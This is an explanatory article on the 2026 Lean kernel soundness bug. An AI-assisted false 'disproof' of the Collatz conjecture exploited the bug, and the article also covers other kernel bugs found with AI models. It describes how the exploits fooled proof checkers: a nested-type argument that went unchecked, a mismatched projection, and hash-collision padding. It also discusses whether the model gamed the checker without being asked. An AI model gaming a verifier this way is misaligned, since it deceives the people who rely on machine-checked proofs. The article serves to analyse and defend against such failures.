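# What the 2026 Lean Collatz kernel bug means for trusting AI-generated formal proofs

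## How Lean checks a proof and what a kernel bug breaks

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. People, and now AI models, use it to write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. The mathematician Thomas Hales writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that Lean is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its users have built a shared library, Mathlib, of nearly 300,000 theorems.

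A small program called the kernel decides whether Lean accepts a finished proof. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. The proof was invalid and exploited a soundness bug, an error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement (de Moura, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026). The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean.

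A bug like this would have worried only a few specialists ten years ago, but it worries more people now because so much AI-written mathematics relies on Lean's verdict. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years of human labour and some 500,000 lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that in August 2026 a team of AI agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, producing the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. That is over five times the size of Mathlib. The companion document, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, counts 29,511 theorems in the finished proof and attributes about 2.5 million of the lines to generated boilerplate. The humans involved wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

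Nobody is going to referee 13 million lines. After Andrew Wiles presented his own proof of Fermat's theorem in 1993, several mathematicians worked on it for two months before one of them found a gap. Wiles took another year to repair it, and the published version ran to 129 pages. Lean gives AI developers a verdict without anyone having to read the proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026) call this an unambiguous success criterion in their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, because the kernel either accepts or rejects a proof, whereas feedback on informal mathematics is vague. Developers can also train models on that signal, though this risks reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. ByteDance, Mistral, DeepSeek and Harmonic have all built systems that work in Lean, as de Moura notes in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*.

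### From source text to verdict

A very small theorem is enough to show the path. Suppose p is true. Then, if q is true as well, p is still true. Adapting an example from Lean's *Propositions and Proofs*, a user could write this as:

```
theorem t1 (p q : Prop) : p → q → p :=
  fun hp => fun hq => hp
```

The first line is the statement, where `Prop` is Lean's type of all propositions. The second line is the proof, which is a function. Lean treats each proposition as a type whose members are its proofs, so a proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. The function above takes a proof of p, named `hp`, and a proof of q, named `hq`, and returns `hp`.

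Lean parses this text into a syntax tree and expands any shorthand in it. The elaborator then turns the result into a fully explicit term, which means filling in whatever the user left out. The user never wrote down what `hp` and `hq` are, and the elaborator has to work out that they are proofs of p and of q. Its output is the proof term, the explicit object that records the proof:

```
fun (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) => hp
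```

The kernel receives this term together with the statement and computes the term's type from the inside out. The innermost part, `hp`, has type p. A function that takes a proof of q and returns `hp` has type q → p. Wrapping that in a function that takes a proof of p gives p → q → p, and the two outermost arguments extend the claim to all propositions p and q. The kernel then compares this type with the user's statement. They match, so Lean adds the theorem to its record of accepted declarations, and later proofs may use it. If the user had returned `hq` by mistake, the computed type would have been p → q → q, and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

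So checking a proof means checking a type. Lean checks a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by the same comparison it uses for `t1`, but the term is far larger. People rarely write such terms by hand. Instead, they call tactics, which are commands that search for a proof and build the term automatically. Lean checks a term built by a tactic the same way as any other.

### Which parts need trust

This division of labour is called the de Bruijn criterion. A proof assistant satisfies it when even its most complicated search procedures produce proof terms that a small checker can verify, so readers can ignore bugs in the search. Tactics, the elaborator and any AI model that writes the proof are all untrusted in this sense, and their errors are harmless as long as the kernel rejects the faulty proofs.

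Lean's kernel is kept small so that people can inspect it and reimplement it from scratch as a cross-check. Freer and Subramanian put the official kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++. It stays that small because Lean handles some work outside it. According to *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, the kernel does not infer missing arguments or separately check that recursive definitions terminate. The elaborator must first rewrite every recursive definition into a fixed pattern of recursion that cannot run forever.

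The kernel still does some intricate work itself, including the handling of inductive types. An inductive type is a data type that its author defines by listing the ways to build its members, called constructors. The standard example is the natural numbers, whose constructors are `zero` and `succ`, which takes a number n to its successor. The kernel uses the list to generate the rule for reasoning about the type case by case, and it checks that the constructors obey the restrictions of Lean's logic. Users can define new inductive types whenever they like, so a gap in these checks is dangerous. Kumar's disproof relied on such a gap in the handling of nested inductive types.

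To reach the gap, the disproof needed a metaprogram, which is Lean code that builds or changes other Lean code. Tactics are metaprograms, and nearly all metaprograms are harmless, but a metaprogram can also send a declaration directly to the kernel, skipping the elaborator's checks. Those checks would have caught the ill-typed term used to exploit the July bug. De Moura still puts the fault in the kernel, which is correct under Lean's design. The design treats the elaborator as untrusted, so soundness cannot depend on the elaborator rejecting bad terms.

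"Trust only the kernel" needs two qualifications. First, in a discussion that Nowak (2025) started on the Lean community's chat, Henrik Böving pointed out that the elaborator could mistranslate a *statement*. The kernel would then correctly check a proof of the wrong theorem. Second, *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, notes that anyone who relies on the verdict of a running Lean session also relies on the rest of Lean, including the parser and elaborator. Exporting the proof term to a file and checking it with a separate program removes that dependence. Both methods still rely on the operating system and the hardware.

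### Axioms and `sorry`

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three, but any user can declare more, and Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is true or even consistent with the others. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems.

- `propext`, propositional extensionality: two propositions that imply each other are equal, so that either can replace the other anywhere.
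- `Quot.sound`, quotient soundness: if a relation links two elements, they become equal in the quotient, the type that results from merging related elements. Lean users can build the integers this way, from pairs of natural numbers (a, b) that stand for a − b.
- `Classical.choice`, choice: given a proof that a type has at least one member, this axiom supplies a member, without any indication of which one.

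Lean's *Axioms and Computation* explains that the three axioms together imply the law of excluded middle (every proposition is either true or false). Anthropic's proof of Fermat's theorem depends only on these three axioms.

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean gives a warning but lets later proofs use the theorem, so the user can work on the rest of the file and finish the proof later. Internally, `sorry` uses an additional axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. Any theorem that depends on an unfinished proof, even indirectly, therefore has `sorryAx` in its axiom listing. Kumar's disproof contained no `sorry`.

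### What follows from one proof of False

Lean defines the proposition `False` as an inductive type with no constructors. Nothing can build a member of this type, so nothing should count as a proof of `False`. To prove a conclusion from a member of an inductive type, one supplies an argument for each constructor, such as `zero` and `succ` for the natural numbers. Since `False` has no constructors, there are no cases to argue, and any conclusion follows. Lean's rule `False.elim` therefore takes a proof of `False` and returns a proof of any proposition.

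Suppose, then, that a faulty kernel accepts some term, call it `bad_term`, as a proof of `False`. Two lines are enough:

```
theorem oops : False := bad_term
theorem absurd_sum : 1 = 0 := False.elim oops
```

The second line is valid Lean. The error is in the first, which the kernel has already accepted. The second line could prove any other statement in place of `1 = 0`, and also that statement's negation, because Lean defines "not P" as "P implies `False`". Kumar could have used `oops` to "prove" the Collatz conjecture as easily as he "disproved" it. The release note for the patched version of Lean (2026) says that a malicious metaprogram could make the kernel accept a proof of `False` "or any other theorem".

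A careless axiom can also make false statements provable. Lean's *Axioms* shows this by assuming `False` as an axiom and deriving 2 = 5. That assumption appears in the axiom listing, but an invalid term that the kernel wrongly accepts counts as a proof, so it need not appear there.

Because of the bug, the kernel's acceptance of a proof is no longer enough to show that a valid proof exists. This doesn't make earlier theorems false, and a proof whose check never runs the faulty code is as good as it was before. The bug matters less to someone who wrote the proof or followed the argument on paper than to someone looking at a few million machine-written lines, who may have no other reason to believe the theorem.

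### A fault in the program, not in the logic

The consequences of a proof of `False` depend on where it comes from. If Lean's rules of reasoning were themselves inconsistent, every checker that implemented them faithfully would accept `False`. The rules would have to change, and some theorems might no longer be provable. Mathematics went through a crisis of this sort after Bertrand Russell discovered the paradox of the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves in 1901. One response was type theory, the family of systems that includes Lean's logic.

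There are good reasons to think Lean's rules are sound. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into the calculus of inductive constructions, the theory from which Lean's logic derives, and translates a version of that calculus back into set theory with extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore imply a contradiction in the strengthened set theory. Lean's logic does have known oddities. For example, the kernel's notion of two terms being equal by definition is not always transitive, and a contrived input can keep the kernel running forever. The manual treats these as harmless to soundness because they can stop the kernel from accepting a proof but don't make it accept a false theorem.

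De Moura classes the July bug as "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". The rules forbade Kumar's term, but the C++ program lacked a check that would have enforced them. This kind of fault is much easier to repair than a flaw in the rules, because the developers can add the check and proofs that obey the rules will still pass. A second program, written separately from the same rules, might also catch what the official kernel misses, which it could not do if the rules were at fault. Until the bug is fixed, though, the distinction does little to help a reader judge a particular theorem, because Lean accepts the false theorem in both cases.

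### The Collatz conjecture

Take any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it; if it is odd, multiply by three and add one. Repeat with the result. The Collatz conjecture is that this process reaches 1 from every starting number. From 6 the sequence runs

6 → 3 → 10 → 5 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1,

and since 1 leads to 4, it then circles through 4, 2, 1 forever. Some starting numbers take much longer, and Scientific American gives the example of 27, which needs 111 steps. Computers have confirmed the conjecture for every number up to 2^71, roughly 2.4 × 10^21, a limit that Barina (2025) reported in *Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture*. There is still no proof. In autumn 2026 ProofAtlas, a site for AI-assisted formal mathematics, listed the full conjecture as open.

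Stating it in Lean is easy. With `collatz_next` for one step of the rule and `iter k` for k repetitions, the programming tutorial Learn X in Y Minutes writes it as

```
∀ n, n > 0 → ∃ k, iter k collatz_next n = 1
```

The Collatz conjecture is stated in Lean ("for every positive n there is a k such that k steps lead from n to 1"), with `sorry` where the proof should go.

To disprove the conjecture, someone would have to show that at least one starting number never reaches 1. Its sequence would either enter a cycle other than 4, 2, 1 or grow past every bound, because a sequence that never repeats can't stay among the finitely many whole numbers below a given bound. Both outcomes are plausible. If the rule for odd numbers is 5n + 1 instead of 3n + 1, then 13 leads through 66, 33, 166, 83, 416, 208, 104, 52 and 26 back to 13, and mathematicians conjecture that the sequences from almost all starting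 numbers grow without bound, as Cook notes in *Collatz conjecture skepticism* (2019). For the original rule, Barina's computation means that every number in a counterexample's sequence would have to be above 2^71, since a sequence that dropped below that limit would go on to reach 1. The negation of the conjecture also follows formally from a proof of `False`, without any such counterexample.

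## How the false Collatz disproof passed the checkers

Kumar's repository contained a Lean proof of the negation of the Collatz conjecture but no counterexample of this kind. The proof derived `False` using a malformed type declaration that the kernel should have rejected, then used `False` to prove the negation.

### From publication to patch

Kumar published the repository on 25 July 2026. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, a research scientist at the Basis Research Institute whose academic work was on maintaining formal proofs, reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it as issue #14576 in Lean's public bug tracker. The short proof left out everything about Collatz, so the developers could see at once that the problem lay in the kernel.

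According to de Moura, the developers pushed a fix an hour after her report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, reviewed the fix and suggested improvements. Lean 4.32.2, which contains the fix, came out the same day.

In the release note for that version, Lean's developers warn that attackers could exploit the bug even against comparator, the tool they recommend for judging proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator rechecks a proof in isolation from the code that produced it, which stops many attacks but could not stop this one, because the malformed declaration was part of the proof itself. A metaprogram had to run once to create the declaration, but after that any unpatched kernel would accept it.

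News of the bug spread before its cause was widely known. Even Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, could report only a rumour about nested inductive types when he wrote *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) on 30 July. The rumour was correct, and de Moura's postmortem of 1 August set out the details.

On 20 August the bug was added to the CVE list, the public catalogue of software security flaws, as CVE-2026-72844. The entry, reproduced in Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), lists every version before 4.32.2 and the first release candidate for 4.33.0 as affected, and gives the bug a severity of 6.8 out of 10. The score combines a high impact on integrity with none on confidentiality or availability, meaning that an attacker could pass off a false theorem as proved but could not use the bug to steal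 data or crash a machine. The victim would first have to run the attacker's metaprogram, for example by building a downloaded project or importing a malicious library.

### How the kernel handles nested types

An inductive type may refer to itself, as the natural numbers do through `succ`. In a nested inductive type, the self-reference sits inside some other type. Trees are the usual example:

```
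inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

This defines a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees below it. A node with an empty list is a leaf. The type `Tree` appears in its own definition, but only as the argument of `List`.

The nesting makes more work for the kernel. To generate the rule for reasoning about trees case by case, it has to know that the trees in the list are themselves parts of the larger tree, and that information is buried in the definition of `List`. The kernel therefore rewrites the declaration. It creates an auxiliary type, called `TreeList` here, which is a copy of `List` made specially for trees:

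```
Tree:      node : TreeList → Tree
TreeList:  nil  : TreeList
           cons : Tree → TreeList → TreeList
```

`nil` is the empty list, and `cons` puts a tree at the front of a list. The nesting is now gone, leaving two plain inductive types that refer to each other. The kernel has a standard procedure for these. It checks both types, generates their rules, and then translates every `TreeList` back into `List Tree`, so the user never sees the auxiliary type.

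This is safe for trees because everything in `List Tree` reappears in `TreeList`. The July bug involved types for which not everything reappears.

### A parameter that disappears

Here is a type with two parameters, a type α and a number n:

```
inductive Labelled (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | mk : α → Labelled α n
```

A member of `Labelled α n` is a member of α with the number n attached to its type as a label. The constructor `mk` has one field, of type α. Programmers call n a phantom parameter because it appears in the resulting type but in no field. Phantom parameters are legitimate and often useful, for example to keep lengths in metres apart from lengths in feet.

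A second type can now nest itself inside the first:

```
inductive Chain where
  | stop : Chain
  | next : Labelled Chain 7 → Chain
```

The kernel replaces `Labelled Chain 7` with an auxiliary type as before. The copy needs a constructor `mk` with one field, of type `Chain`:

```
Chain:          stop : Chain
                next : LabelledChain → Chain
LabelledChain:  mk   : Chain → LabelledChain
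```

The rewritten declaration doesn't contain the 7, because no field mentioned it. Before the fix, the kernel type-checked only that declaration. It then translated `LabelledChain` back into `Labelled Chain 7` and added `Chain` to its record of accepted declarations without ever checking the 7.

A 7 in that position is harmless, but a metaprogram could have put any expression there, including a meaningless one such as the successor of the truth value `true`. The kernel would have dropped the expression, approved the rest, and then restored the expression to a declaration it now treated as checked.

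There are several known ways to bypass the kernel's checks in Lean. A debugging option turns them off, one function adds declarations without checking them, and anyone with access to the compiled files that Lean loads can alter them. Kumar's proof used none of these. According to the CVE entry, Lean checked the declaration in the ordinary way, with kernel checking set to its maximum, and the proof of `False` depended on no axioms.

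### From an ill-typed term to False

A meaningless label is not a contradiction by itself, but it is dangerous because the kernel does not recheck declarations it has accepted, and later steps rely on the types in them being correct. Someone who gets a well-chosen ill-typed term into an accepted declaration can therefore make the kernel use it in later reasoning.

The term in Kumar's proof was a malformed projection. In Lean, a structure is an inductive type with a single constructor, which makes it a record with numbered fields. A projection takes out one field. Internally, it consists of a structure's name, a field number (counting from 0) and the value to take the field from. The value has to belong to the named structure.

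Suppose `Box` is a structure whose field 0 holds a whole number, and `Certificate` is a structure whose field 0 holds a proof of `False`. Lean allows both definitions. Anyone can build a `Box`, but nobody can build a `Certificate`, because that would require a proof of `False`.

Now let b be a `Box` containing 5, and consider the projection with the name `Certificate`, the field number 0 and the value b. A type checker should reject this because b is not a `Certificate`. Without that check, the expression is a proof of `False` if we go by the name, but the number 5 if we go by the contents of b. A kernel that takes the type from the name will therefore treat an ordinary number as a proof of `False`. Security researchers call this kind of error type confusion, and the CVE entry classifies the Lean bug that way.

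The real term was more roundabout. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, a public test the developers later made from the exploit, describes a term that applies the projection for one structure to a value of an unrelated structure, then applies the same projection to the result. Lean's kernel saves time by caching, or storing results for reuse, and it finds them again using hashes, which are short numbers computed from expressions. Kumar's proof disguised the term by padding two different expressions until their hashes and approximate depths matched, which defeated the caching. The CVE entry treats the collision as a technique for reaching the flaw, not as its cause.

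The same entry attributes two faults to the official kernel: it did not check the arguments of nested types, and it did not verify that the structure named in a projection matches the value. De Moura attributes only the first to the official kernel and the second to nanoda. His account fits better with the effect of the 28 July fix, which made the kernel check the types of the arguments it had been dropping. The patched kernel rejects the exploit, but checking those arguments would not have helped if the kernel had been unable to detect a mismatched projection.

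### Why nanoda accepted the same proof

Nanoda, a separate program that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did not have the official kernel's bug. It checked the arguments of nested types, including phantom ones. But the hidden argument in Kumar's proof contained a projection, and old versions of nanoda did not verify the structure name in a projection. In the example above, they would confirm that `b` was a `Box` with a field 0 without checking whether `Box` matched the projection's structure name, `Certificate`.

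The proof needed a single expression that exploited two unrelated bugs. The expression had to be in an argument that the official kernel did not check, and it had to be malformed in the one way that nanoda failed to detect. Because the official kernel ignored the argument completely, whoever built the proof could put any malformed expression there, including one that nanoda would miss. The successor of `true` would also have passed the official kernel, but nanoda would have rejected it. Lean's release note likewise states that the nature of the kernel bug allowed a proof to exploit it together with an unrelated bug in an external checker.

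| Checker | Checks the hidden argument | Checks the structure name in a projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel before 4.32.2 | no | yes, but never gets to this one | accepts |
| nanoda before its July fix | yes | no | accepts |
| nanoda after its July fix | yes | yes | rejects |
| Official kernel from 4.32.2 | yes | yes | rejects |

Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came a week before Gopinathan's report, around 21 July. By those dates, the corrected nanoda had been available for about four days when Kumar published. Paulson's remark that nanoda "was also fooled" is true only of the version before the fix. Anyone who ran the newest nanoda on the proof that Saturday should have seen a rejection, three days before anyone reported the kernel bug.

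A third checker, lean4lean, had the kernel bug too. Mario Carneiro wrote the checker in Lean and ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel, so it was missing the same check.

### Why ordinary Lean code would not have worked

Kumar's metaprogram bypassed the elaborator, which has to work out the type of every argument a user writes, even if no constructor field uses it. For `Labelled Chain 7`, the elaborator checks that 7 is a natural number, as `Labelled` requires of its second argument. It would reject the successor of `true` there.

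The malformed projection is hard to write in source text. When a user asks for a field of `b`, the elaborator picks the structure from the type of `b`, so the user can't supply the wrong structure name. If the user instead calls the projection function of `Certificate` by name, the elaborator reports that `b` has the wrong type. Printing the bad declaration from Kumar's proof as source text and feeding it back into Lean produces the same kind of error.

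Kumar's metaprogram avoided these errors by assembling the declaration in its internal form with the wrong structure name, which the untrusted part of Lean checked more strictly than the trusted part did.

Some people in the discussion that followed concluded that Lean should remove or restrict metaprogramming. De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker who could not use a metaprogram could still write Lean's compiled files directly or change the computer's memory, bypassing the elaborator either way. His argument seems right for anyone who receives proofs from strangers, since a stranger need not use Lean's front end to produce the file. But the elaborator's checks did give people writing Lean by hand real protection from this bug, and an honest user would have been very unlikely to run into it.

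### The repair

The first fix, #14577, closes the gap directly by making the kernel check the type of the whole nested expression, `Labelled Chain 7` in the example, before replacing it with an auxiliary type. The argument still disappears from the auxiliary type, but by then the kernel has checked it.

A follow-up, #14582, addresses the replacement's assumption that a parameter stays the same throughout a type. In a list of numbers, for instance, the rest of the list after the first entry is also a list of numbers. The kernel relies on this when it makes its specialised copy, because it fills in the parameters only once. An argument can be well typed without staying the same, so #14582 makes the kernel check that the arguments act as parameters, in addition to the type check added by the first fix. Arthur Adjedj had raised a related case, in which a parameter is not uniform, and the developers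 added a test for it alongside the test for the original exploit.

Both tests are in the Kernel Arena, a public suite that runs many Lean checkers on the same valid and invalid proofs. The exploit is about 1,100 lines long in exported form, short enough for a person to read through. Fifteen of the nineteen programs that Lean lists for this test reject it, including the current official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. Version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts it, as does a program that reads the file without checking anything.

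### What the AI did and what Kumar intended

It is less clear how the proof came about. De Moura writes that Kumar produced it "with AI assistance" but does not say which parts the model did. The model presumably helped to choose the malformed projection, because de Moura also reports that Kumar could not rule out that it had seen the nanoda bug report, which would hardly matter otherwise.

A person or a model seems to have designed the finished proof to get past the checkers, rather than running into the bug during an honest attempt on Collatz. The proof contains padding that makes the hashes and depths of expressions match, and such matches do not usually happen by accident.

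Given his background, Kumar also seems unlikely to have believed he had settled Collatz. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) describes him as a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, where he studied how AI systems find shortcuts that satisfy the wording of a rule but not its purpose. He had earlier helped to create CakeML, a compiler proved correct down to the machine instructions.

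Accounts of Kumar's motives differ. In one, he found the contradiction while investigating the proof. In the other, he already knew of the bug and cheekily used it to publicize his company's launch. The accounts are partly compatible, since he could have found the contradiction in the model's output and then decided to use it as a stunt. What the episode shows about AI depends on whether Kumar asked the model to find a way past the kernel. If he did, the disproof shows what a skilled person can do with a strong model, but if the model cheated without being asked, it is an example of reward hacking or something close to it.

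The way the bug came out gives some support to the publicity account. Security researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the developers first and publish later. Kumar instead published a sensational theorem, and Gopinathan reported the bug three days later. The credits also reflect some uncertainty about Kumar's role. Lean's release note lists Kumar as the discoverer and Gopinathan as the reporter, while the CVE entry lists Gopinathan as the finder and Kumar under "other".

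He also had a commercial interest in the result. Kumar is co-founder and chief technology officer of Sequent, a London company that uses AI to search for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. Sequent sells the assurance that a checker without any AI in it confirms every step of a proof, so it stood to benefit from a demonstration that the most popular proof assistant had accepted a false theorem. The company grew out of a flaw in a trusted program, the compiler for Vyper, a programming language for the Ethereum blockchain. Sequent's chief executive, Charles Cooper, had accidentally introduced the flaw, and attackers used it in July 2023 to take more than $60 million. Kumar then offered to help prove the compiler correct.

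Sources disagree about which checker Sequent relies on. According to the account that treats the disproof as publicity, it is Candle, which Kumar co-wrote as a formally verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. Dina, reporting on Sequent's $2.2 million funding round in November 2026, names HOL4, a different program from the same family. Sequent may have used both, or switched from one to the other between July and November. Kumar's stake is much the same either way, because both programs compete with Lean and rest on a simpler logic. The episode also brought Candle some attention. Five days after Kumar published, Paulson recommended HOL Light and HOL4 to readers whose main concern is soundness, and called Candle "the ultimate" choice.

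The bug was real, whatever Kumar hoped to gain from it. But the disproof is a less reliable sample of AI-written proofs because someone with a reason to embarrass Lean, and the expertise to do it, chose it for publication.

### Two bugs in one week

The proof depended on a bug in nanoda that Chen reported only days before Kumar published. De Moura gives two explanations for the timing.

Kumar believes that he and the model found the nanoda bug independently, and that Chen found it at about the same time by coincidence. He concedes that he cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that the model found Chen's report and used it. A public bug report describes what a checker fails to verify, which is the information needed to choose an expression that the checker will accept.

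Breitner hypothesizes that the bugs surfaced together because models strong enough to find them had recently become available. Several people with access to such models would then independently start to find old bugs at around the same time. One other case from the same week fits this hypothesis. In the notes for version 4.32.1, released on 22 July, Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with discovering a different soundness bug in the kernel.

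Breitner's idea explains the cluster of discoveries better than chance does, but it doesn't explain how one proof came to combine two of them. Either the model or Kumar found the nanoda bug independently, or one of them learned of it from Chen's report. The version of nanoda that the proof passed is weak evidence for independent discovery. Someone working from the report would probably have known that a fix was out or on its way, and that the exploit would fail against an up-to-date nanoda, while someone who had found the bug alone and tested against a copy downloaded a week earlier might not have. But a model that had read the report could have used it without mentioning the fix, and Kumar does not claim to know which happened.

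## Other Lean kernel bugs found in 2026

Kumar's exploit used one of eight soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed between 22 July and 21 August 2026. People working with AI models found all eight. An earlier exploit appeared in January. Its author seems to have worked it out by hand, and Lean users disagreed about whether it showed a kernel bug.

For anyone who checks proofs from strangers, it matters whether an exploit survives export to a text file that a separate process then checks. The file contains only the proof's declarations, so export removes exploits that tamper with the memory of a running Lean session but preserves those that consist of a bad declaration. Comparator checks exported proofs, so when Lean's developers note that a bug affects comparator users, they mean that it survives export.

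### A corrupted number

James Hanson's *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (2026), posted on 4 January, contains a short Lean file that "proves" Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel does arithmetic on natural numbers with fast built-in routines. Hanson used an unsafe operation to relabel the negative integer −4,294,967,296 as a natural number, then had a metaprogram send it to the kernel inside a declaration. The routines can't handle such an object, and they evaluated it as neither at most 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor greater than that. Any theorem follows from this contradiction, and the axiom listing showed only `propext`.

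Two tools for rechecking Lean proofs, lean4checker and SafeVerify, wrongly accepted the file. SafeVerify loads Lean's compiled files, which preserve the corrupted object. Exporting the proof to a text file defeats the exploit, because the number is written as an ordinary 4294967296 and the proof then fails to check. Hanson noted that someone could in principle have used the trick to collect bounties on TheoremMarketplace, a site that offers rewards for Lean proofs. The site's developer replied that it used play money because he wasn't sure it was robust.

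Hanson did not know whether to call this a soundness bug. Böving, who worked on comparator, thought the numbers distracted from the real issue. In his view, the everyday kernel is designed for well-meaning users and objects built by Lean's normal means, and anyone willing to violate those conditions could just as well forge a compiled file that points the kernel at the wrong part of memory. The maintainer of SafeVerify still considered it a bug, because he felt that a kernel that handles natural numbers natively should do so robustly. He patched his own tool within hours.

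Böving added that he would almost bet that someone could fool the kernel's equality check by building a term with a false hash. In August a model used hashes to fool the check without having to falsify any.

### An unsuccessful search in March

In March Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search several checkers for proofs of `False`. It found seven in Rocq, a proof assistant whose logic is close to Lean's, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, but none in Lean's official kernel. Stérin cautioned that experts gave better tips for the Rocq search, so the result is a poor basis for ranking Rocq against Lean.

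The fact that Stérin's search found nothing turned out to be a poor basis for trusting Lean's kernel as well. The Kernel Arena later tested version 4.28.0 of the official kernel, released on 17 February (Lean, 2026). That version accepted the Collatz exploit and several others discovered in July and August, so at least four of the eight bugs were already in the kernel when Stérin searched.

### A leftover assumption

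The first of the eight is the bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers fixed it three days before Kumar published. To check a function such as `fun h => …`, the kernel temporarily replaces `h` with a free variable, a name that stands for an arbitrary member of the right type. If `h` is a proof of some hypothesis, introducing the free variable amounts to assuming that hypothesis. No free variable may remain in a finished declaration, because the declaration would then rest on something nobody has proved.

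The kernel enforced this for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, whose values Lean hides from later computation. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711*, an attacker could use the gap to introduce an opaque constant of type `False`. OffSeq says the fix came in 4.32.2, but the Lean (2026) release note lists it in 4.32.1, which was released six days earlier.

Hulin's exploit fails when the proof is exported and checked in a separate process, because the malicious metaprogram has to run in the same process as the kernel. Lean's developers say that a metaprogram running there already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

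### What OpenAI's security model found

After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI offered the Lean FRO the help of an AI model specialized in cybersecurity. De Moura lists six fixes that came out of this and calls the errors behind them programming mistakes. Not all of them would have let anyone prove a false theorem. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.0, dated 10 August, sort them as follows:

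- #14613 fixes a soundness bug that survives export.
- #14609 and #14616 fix soundness bugs that do not survive export.
- #14607 fixes a possible soundness issue that does not survive export either.
- #14608 and #14615 fix errors that are not known to affect soundness.

The bug behind #14613 involves proof irrelevance, the rule that any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal. The rule is convenient because mathematicians rarely care which proof of a lemma they are using, but it is only safe if data can't be extracted from a proof. Suppose that each proof of some proposition contained either `true` or `false`, and that a projection could extract the value. A proof containing `true` would equal a proof containing `false`, so `true` would equal `false`, which is a contradiction. The kernel therefore rejects projections that extract data from a proof, and to do so it must determine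 which types are propositions.

Lean sorts types into numbered levels, with propositions at level 0 and ordinary data types such as the natural numbers at level 1. A level can also be a formula, and `imax 1 0` evaluates to 0. The kernel checked for a literal 0 without evaluating the formula, so it failed to recognize a type at level `imax 1 0` as a proposition and allowed the projection. The exploit in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-imax-prop"* then invokes proof irrelevance using a second way of writing the same type, which the kernel does recognize as a proposition. The exploit is 321 lines long in exported form and depends on no axioms.

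#14616 concerns the auxiliary types that the kernel creates for nested inductive types. The kernel gives them names containing `_nested`, and an attacker could choose a name that clashed with one. The kernel now rejects declarations with such names. #14609 closes a hole in the module system, which governs what one Lean file can see of another, and #14607 adds more checks for leftover free variables of the kind Hulin had exploited.

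The developers also added checks that do not fix any known bug. One of these, #14631, makes the kernel check the structure's name when it compares two projections. Old versions of nanoda ignored that name.

### How a recursion rule lost an argument

The developers released another set of kernel fixes in version 4.33.1, eleven days after 4.33.0. Selsam had reported a flaw in how the kernel records which terms are equal, and an OpenAI agent had then used it to build two separate proofs of `False`. One of them, listed in the Kernel Arena as "rec-missing-ih", is much more intricate than the July exploits.

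Its target is the recursor, the rule that the kernel generates for reasoning about an inductive type case by case. For the natural numbers, the recursor takes a result `z` for zero and a function `s` for the successor case, and it computes like this:

```
rec z s zero      =  z
rec z s (succ n)  =  s n (rec z s n)
```

The function `s` takes two arguments, the number `n` and the result for `n`. In a proof by induction, the second argument is the induction hypothesis. The kernel builds the recursor in two passes. One determines its type, which fixes how many arguments `s` must accept, and the other writes the computation rules above. If the passes disagreed and the rule contained only `s n`, `s` would still lack its second argument, and whatever came next in the expression would take the place of the induction hypothesis.

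The exploit needs a kernel check whose result differs between passes to make them disagree. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes how the exploit gets such a check.

It begins with three functions, called A, B and C here. The kernel finds A equal to B, and B equal to C, by proof irrelevance. But if it compares A with C directly, it finds them different. The proofs inside A and C prove different propositions, one about the number 1 and the other about 0, so proof irrelevance doesn't apply. The kernel's equality check is therefore not transitive, one of the oddities that Lean's manual treats as harmless.

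Caching made it dangerous. The kernel used a data structure called union-find to group terms it had found equal. Once it had confirmed that A equals B and that B equals C, all three were in one group, and a lookup would report A and C as equal. But the kernel did this lookup only if A and C had the same hash. Otherwise, it compared them afresh and found them unequal.

A term's hash depends on everything in it, including the free variables the kernel creates as it runs. The kernel numbers these variables in order, so they are predictable. The exploit pads A and C so that their hashes collide when they contain the variables from the pass that works out the recursor's type, but not when they contain the variable from the pass that writes the rules.

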